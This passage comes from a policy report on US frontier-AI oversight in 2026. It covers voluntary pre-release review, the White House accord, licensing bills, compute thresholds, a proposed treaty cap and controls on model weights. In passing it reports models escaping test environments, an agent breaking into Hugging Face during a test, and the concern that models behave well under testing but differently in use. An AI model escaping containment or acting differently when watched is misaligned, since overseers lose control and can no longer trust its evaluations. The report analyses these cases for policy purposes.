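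OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, shows how the voluntary process worked in these conditions. Before the launch, the company showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

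The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, cites this episode in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as proof that the system is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI attributed the delay to the government's request and mentioned no legal order or failed test. The article claims that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, but it is plausible given what executives said about the risk of skipping a review.

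In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though two governments had found its safeguards easy to defeat. In 2026 a request from the White House was enough to keep a model from the public for about twelve days. Testing was still voluntary under its written terms, but by then a company had good reason to think that refusing a request might harm it more than a short delay would.

### The unpublished framework

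The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join a process they could not read about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

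The framework's contents are known only from people who were told about them. Ramkumar's sources said that it covers only closed American models, whose developers don't release the weights, and only those with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the most likely to be affected, while Meta and Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit anything. The sources also expected companies and the White House to disagree over what counts as "state-of-the-art".

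The exemption for open models probably reflects competition with China, whose companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. It is an awkward choice on safety grounds, because early testing is more valuable for open models, whose weights nobody can recall after release. The exemption does less harm while open models trail the frontier in cyber abilities, since a review limited to the most capable models might not cover them anyway.

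Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, saw a deeper problem in the lack of a predictable process set out in law. He wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued instead that secrecy favours the big companies because they have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Both could be right, since a large company may bear most of the burden of review and still benefit from knowing what the reviewers want. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

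The Commerce Department's centre has a role in the framework, but in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may speed up decisions, but it would also put the people who run the tests alongside those who decide whether to ask a company for a delay.

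### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. While the June order covered what the government may see before a release, the accord covers how companies supervise themselves and calls for four layers of control at each company. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

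| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
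| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports of the team and the auditor | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball described the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a decision to stick with self-regulation. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to carry them out whether or not that happens.

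The White House commitments of 2023 were about testing models. The accord is more demanding in one important respect, because it also requires someone outside the company to check whether the company's safety controls work in practice. This was a sensible addition after a summer in which models had repeatedly escaped their test environments. The accord's dates also make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises.

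The quality of the audits is much less certain. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would meet the December deadline. If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, its report goes to a committee of the company's own board, which is responsible for having the problem fixed. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release in the meantime.

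## Licensing: the US proposals that did not become law

In June 2026 the White House had to ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Under a licensing law, it could have withheld permission instead, because a developer would have to keep its model private until an official approved it. If officials only had the power to stop dangerous models, a developer could release its model unless they acted in time.

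Members of Congress from both parties proposed licensing frontier models in 2023 and 2024, but Congress enacted none of these proposals. Most of the 2026 proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring developers to get permission first.

### What a licence would require

A licensing law could cover every AI company, only models above a compute threshold, or only particular uses such as facial recognition. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three tiers of licence for models above certain compute thresholds. The proposal would also ban some capabilities outright, including unauthorised self-replication.

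The stage at which a developer needs a licence matters as much as the threshold. Requiring a licence to train can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but officials have to decide before anyone can test it. If a licence is required only for release, officials can examine the finished model, but by then someone could steal the weights, and the developer may already be using the model internally.

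Applicants also need to know what they must prove. An inspector can check a company's procedures fairly easily, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Evidence about the model itself would be more useful but is much harder to produce. Finally, the law has to specify which official can refuse a license, when a decision is due, and where applicants can appeal, usually a court. Without a deadline, an agency could block a model by never reaching a decision.

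### The designs of 2023 and 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. To get a licence, companies would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants.

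These conditions mostly concern how a company works. The senators did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before the body refused a licence, and they set no compute threshold, deadline or route of appeal. They foresaw that the industry might capture its regulator, and wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Their plan would also have let victims sue and imposed export controls on advanced models.

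In Gladstone's action plan, Harris and colleagues proposed a licensing agency called FAISA. It would have intervened earlier, because it would have licensed training as well as deployment. Officials would therefore have had to decide whether to approve some models before anyone knew what the models could do.

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a narrower design that dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. According to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), it covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The senators took the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and expected officials to review it regularly.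 Nobody had yet developed a model that the framework would cover, according to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

Under this design, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have had to report big customers and check who they were. Developers would have had to notify the overseer before training a model, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft. They would have needed a licence only before releasing it.

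Officials would then have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. They could have licensed a low-risk model for open-source release and restricted a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. This is the most useful idea in the three designs, because a regulator could allow the uses it could justify without letting the developer publish the weights. But the senators did not explain how much protection was "sufficient", and they did not describe an appeals process.

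They also left open who would decide, suggesting the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of agencies modelled on the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

| Design | Who would need a licence | When | Basis for the decision | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or of models for high-risk uses | No exact stage given | The company's programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | Independent oversight body |
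| Gladstone's FAISA, February 2024 | Leading companies with models above a compute threshold | Before training and before deployment | Rules written by the agency | New federal agency |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Developers of certain models above 10²⁶ operations | Before release | Safeguards against four threats | One of four possible bodies |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the senators' framework but thought it too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that highly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. The objection is serious because a model could have passed an evaluation limited to the four threats and received a license even if its developer could not control it.

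### How the early proposals ended

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Sam Altman was a prominent industry supporter of licensing that year but later changed his position. Congress did not enact the framework.

Romney and his colleagues sent their design to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI and asked for public comments by 17 May 2024. The working group published its roadmap for AI policy that month and left out licensing. Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House at the time, so the change of government in January 2025 cannot explain that decision.

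Gladstone AI also softened its request to Congress. In a June 2024 guide for lawmakers, it emphasised how well its recommendations fitted the frameworks already under discussion and called on Congress only to "explore" licensing.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill in the US Senate in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed for its tests, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a system without complying, even as open source, would pay at least $1 million a day.

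The bill resembles a licensing scheme, but it does not set a standard that a system must meet. The department would test a system for dangers such as loss of control and give the developer a formal report. The bill would not let officials forbid a release because of bad results. It also does not specify whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish, so a slow department might still delay a release.

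The senators' 2025 bill would still require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, including licensing requirements based on the test results. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted Congress to create a licensing body immediately, but now they wanted it to collect evidence first. Even this milder bill saw no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to a June 2026 copy of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the bill tracker LegisLetter.

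### The case for permission before release

GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered dangerous abilities that the next generation of models might have, including designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues could not say how likely these abilities were, but they thought the chance was high enough to justify regulation aimed at frontier models. They added that the right rules "may even include licensing requirements".

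That is a cautious endorsement, and their argument supports compulsory safety rules more clearly than it supports licences. A government does not need to approve each model to set standards and punish companies that break them. A licence, which requires a check before release, becomes necessary when punishment would come too late. Fines would not undo a biological attack, for example, and model weights cannot be retrieved once thousands of people have downloaded them.

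Supporters also argue that developers should not judge their own models. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and expects a rival to release one soon, has strong reasons to decide that its own is safe. Anthropic's weaker promise to pause shows how this pressure affects even a company that advertises its caution. A licensing law would apply to every American developer, so a careful company would lose less by waiting, although the law would not slow down developers abroad.

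### The case against

A licensing agency needs a test it can defend, and no agreed test of an AI model's safety exists. In 2024, when testers could get around the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and competing models, an agency would have had to refuse nearly every applicant or grant licenses that meant very little.

Supporters of licensing can answer that officials could assess a few specific dangers, as Romney's group proposed, instead of measuring safety in general. This is a good answer for some kinds of misuse, because testers can check, for example, whether a model gives someone more help with a weapon than public sources do. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model may behave well during a test and differently once people are using it.

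Licences can also protect the companies that already hold them. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions of dollars in revenue, which a new competitor cannot do. A high compute threshold avoids much of this problem by exempting small companies. But computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will eventually catch smaller firms. The regulator will then want to raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow developers to build equally capable models with less computation.

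A badly designed licence would harm open models most. A developer that publishes its weights cannot limit the model to vetted customers or switch it off later, so a licence that required either would effectively ban publication. Much of the burden would fall on researchers and small companies that build on free models. The tiers proposed in 2024 would reduce that burden by letting low-risk models through. Some extra caution is reasonable for the most capable models, because their release is irreversible and the regulator can only prevent it beforehand. The case for requiring licences is much weaker for open models well behind the frontier.

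Regulators make mistakes too. They have an incentive to delay approvals, because they will have to explain themselves in public if a model they approved kills people, but few people will blame them for the benefits lost while a useful model waits. An approval can also give customers false confidence if the tests missed something. Politicians may interfere as well, as critics feared when the White House moved closer to the American testing centre in 2026.

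Deadlines, written reasons and quick appeals would limit these errors, but the senators' 2023 and 2024 frameworks included none of them. A licence to release a few very capable models, with tests for specific dangers, would avoid the worst objections to a general licence to develop AI.

### The proposals of 2026

The proposals before Congress in late 2026 describe procedure in much more detail than the early frameworks did. Only one of the five in the table would clearly require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

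| Proposal | Permission before release? | How the government could stop a model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | In a House committee; one sponsor was rewriting it in November |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Not settled | The government blocks a model that it judges unsafe | Under negotiation in mid-September, with no published text |
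| Anthropic's draft bill | No | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge | A private draft in early November, shared with members of Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No | The Homeland Security Department orders a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee on 26 November |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Yes, for high-risk systems | Officials refuse approval, or inspectors trigger a shutdown | Not yet introduced as a bill on 28 November |

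#### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the catastrophic-risk rules from their Great American AI Act in the House of Representatives as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time they release the model, but they would not need anyone's approval.

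The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. This requirement would apply to companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That would be very difficult to calculate, since nobody has reliable figures for either the benefits or the risk.

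If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, even if it had never been released to the public.

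The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but until that order came, it could challenge the provisional one there only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore keep a product off the market for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

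The same section would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Officials could no longer use export law for that purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, though whether it also had other aims is open to dispute. They might still try to justify an export order on different grounds.

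Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The sponsors have since disagreed about state laws. The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let them keep stricter rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

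#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could go to federal court. The senators had not agreed how much power officials should have or who should run the tests.

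The answers to these questions determine whether the draft would create a licence. If a developer had to wait for a government test before every release, the power to block a release would work like a licence. If officials could act only when they happened to learn of a danger, that power would be closer to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft also resembles the FRONTIER Act, but it involves a judge much earlier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

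Requiring the government to go to a judge first would protect companies from hasty or political decisions. It would also delay action in an emergency and leave a technical dispute to someone who may know little about AI. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, because the Commerce Department had held back two of its models without going to court first, though that doesn't make the safeguard a bad one. The high threshold and the need for a judge would make the power hard to use against a danger that officials only suspected.

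#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Homeland Security Department could order developers to use that ability after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

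Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, which leaves a large gap. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach made the bill topical, but the bill might not have applied to it because the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use is better suited to such cases, although officials would still have to find a risk of catastrophe.

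Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, which should help him if he has to introduce it again.

#### Jayapal's charters

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed the closest equivalent to the 2023 licensing proposals, though hers is considerably stricter. Her office announced the plan on 1 October in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Each charter would need renewal every ten years.

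To release a high-risk system, a chartered company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and obtain federal approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and government inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

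Jayapal compares the system with bank supervision. Her framework also uses the charter for aims that have little to do with testing models. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, their boards would need union and public-interest members, and they would have to pay for copyrighted training material. Each condition may have merit, but each gives another group a reason to oppose the whole plan. The framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter. If Congress had to vote on every large developer, companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for their own approval and against their rivals'.

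#### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Developers would have no way to get permission during the pause.

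The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, which improves the prospects of stricter bills, though Trump can still veto them. Any introduced bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

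## Training compute: reporting thresholds but no caps

Several of the American bills take their figure of 10²⁶ operations from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required a company planning a larger training run to inform the government but allowed the run to go ahead, whereas a compute cap at the same figure would have prohibited it.

A government needs much better evidence to defend a compute cap than a reporting threshold, because setting a cap at the wrong level does more harm. If a reporting threshold is too low, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms, and if it is too high, officials miss some models. A cap that is too low stops people from building useful models, and one that is too high may allow the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

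### What companies had to report

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The act lets the president demand information from companies, so the administration could act without Congress. The Commerce Department reasoned that military suppliers would come to depend on advanced AI, so officials needed to know who was building it, how reliable it was and how well its developers protected it. This power to collect information did not allow officials to forbid a training run.

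The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports on "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they protected those weights.

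Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, this included any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, or a model's ability to copy itself, but a company that had run none had nothing to report.

The order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power if it had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre. The Commerce Secretary could replace all these figures and had to update them regularly.

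Commerce first collected the information through a compulsory survey, sent out on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have notified the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from the department. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster had to be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting one by spreading it over several buildings.

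The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is roughly two months of one employee's time at each. The department also noted that the threshold was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the first reports would mostly have concerned future models. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

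Commerce never finished its reporting rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The Biden administration came closer to a cap in its last week, when it issued an export rule on AI chips. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, though a country could raise its limit through an agreement with Washington. The rule would have restricted computing power abroad without limiting the size of any American training run. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration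 announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

### Converting operations into chips and days

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations if the whole cluster worked on one model without long interruptions. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁹ for the cluster. The rate per chip is about 40% of the rated peak of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, at the numerical precision developers often use. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other.

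The same 100,000 chips have a theoretical maximum of about 10²⁰ operations a second, the order's reporting threshold for clusters. The smallest reportable cluster could complete a reportable training run in about a month. A developer with a quarter as many chips could do it in four months, and would still have had to report the run.

Gladstone's action plan used the calculation in reverse, working out how much computing power to allow from a chosen length of time. In the example by Harris and colleagues, a hostile developer would need 18 months to match GPT-4. OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4 took, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so the developer could use no more than about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the same speed per chip, that is roughly 1,000 chips, and governments would have to supervise every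 larger cluster.

This result assumes that the rogue developer keeps using the same chips and algorithms. If the computation needed for a GPT-4 equivalent fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would drop to about 350 chips after one year and fewer than 120 after two. Faster chips would lower it further.

The plan also gave an example of a tiered system, with the first duties at 10²³ operations, stricter ones at 10²⁴ and a prohibition from 10²⁵. GPT-4 was already above the 10²⁵ threshold, according to the outside estimates. When a reviewer criticised the numbers as too low, Edouard Harris replied that they were examples, not recommendations. He said they showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that any concrete figure might soon be out of date. The reviewer accepted the correction but thought people would treat the figures as proposals anyway. Gladstone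 did recommend a ban at some level of compute, but it did not recommend outlawing models like GPT-4.

### A full cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, does recommend specific numbers. It contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than people at every mental task until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

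The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would remain free of controls. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

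| Training operations | What the figure marks | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring begin in the treaty by Scher and colleagues | 7 hours |
| 10²³ | Biden's reporting threshold for biological models | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | The ban begins in the treaty by Scher and colleagues | 29 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimates for GPT-4 | 19 months |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's reporting threshold for other models | 8 years |

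To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what owners do with them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would need many more chips to break the ban quickly.

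Countries would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could then take stronger action to disrupt a project. The treaty would last until the dangers had passed, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues list its drawbacks, including losing the benefits of more capable AI, giving up the American lead in the technology and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency between countries.

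### Objections and replies

Better algorithms make any fixed limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, faster than the annual halving British officials cited in 2023. At the faster rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three years' time would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ now, more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven. A cap might encourage such discoveries, because developers who can't use more computation have a stronger reason to use it efficiently.

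Supporters of thresholds reply that officials can update the number. Biden's order required updates, but Commerce suggested that these might limit how many more companies had to report as the technology spread, which would mean raising the threshold. The pressure to raise a cap would be much greater, since every developer near the limit would want a higher one.

To deal with this problem, the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that a cap would otherwise fail. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to find violations. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a researcher has thought of a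 better algorithm. Many improvements would also make harmless systems cheaper, so officials would struggle to separate permitted from forbidden research.

Training computation is also a poor measure of danger. Biden effectively acknowledged this in his order, which set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. A model's training data and software tools affect what it can do, and newer models can solve harder problems by using more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not restrict. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty depends on large-scale training remaining important.

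One remedy is to add other criteria. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, asked Congress for thresholds that would include training computation among other measures. Test scores could help decide which finished models need extra supervision, but they are much less useful for a cap on training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can, however, estimate the computation they will use before they start training.

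Scher and colleagues answer that uncertainty about dangerous abilities is a reason to set the cap low. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that the halt should come before anyone trains a dangerous system because controlling its use afterwards would be harder. The argument is persuasive if the risk is close to that high. People who think extinction very unlikely could reasonably object that a low cap would sacrifice medical and scientific advances for little gain in safety.

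A national cap would also do little to restrain developers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

One proposal for enforcing an international cap is to track chips, which is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips and few companies can make them. But tracking only new chips would miss those already in use, and inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to data centres. The United States and China would each have to let a rival see some of their most sensitive facilities. This makes an international cap far harder to adopt than Biden's reporting duty, which his administration could impose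 on American companies under an existing law.

### Calls to pace or pause development

No government appears to have capped training compute as of early December 2026. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the thresholds in American state laws trigger duties but do not forbid larger training runs.

Calls for a slowdown have nevertheless grown. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in Congress in September 2026.

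In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. They believed their companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would be dangerous. They asked for the ability to slow down later and did not propose a limit on compute.

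IFP, an American think tank, examined these claims and found some evidence that automation was advancing quickly, but was less sure how much this would speed up AI progress. It noted that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, saw no recent acceleration in its measurements as of August 2026. IFP also criticised "pacing" as a vague term that could cover many policies.

It suggested a narrower meaning, in which experts would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. This could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. A threshold based on the research would address the danger more directly than a count of operations, but officials would need far more information from inside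 the companies to apply it.

IFP therefore recommended that CAISI and industry develop technology to verify how companies use their chips, and build a data centre where outsiders could check everything. It proposed giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its regular budget. It also warned that if governments did not prepare, a public backlash could lead to cruder measures such as a ban on new AI data centres, which would restrict both the use of existing models and the training of new ones.

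## Model weights: no restriction in 2024, an export order in 2026

Unlike a compute cap, which applies before a model exists, controls on weights limit who may hold or use a finished model. In July 2024 a US government study advised against such controls on open models for the time being. Six months later the Commerce Department wrote a control for closed models, but abandoned it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 the department restricted two closed models by sending a letter to a single company.

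### A study that advised waiting

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but did not rule them out for the future.

NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. If a downloadable model helps an attacker no more than a search engine does, banning it protects nobody and deprives researchers of the model. NTIA also argued that a ban would make the missing evidence on risks harder to gather, since outsiders learn about them by studying the model.

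The agency recommended that officials first collect evidence through research and through audits of the best closed models. Closed models are a useful guide because open ones tend to reach the same abilities later. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses in advance.

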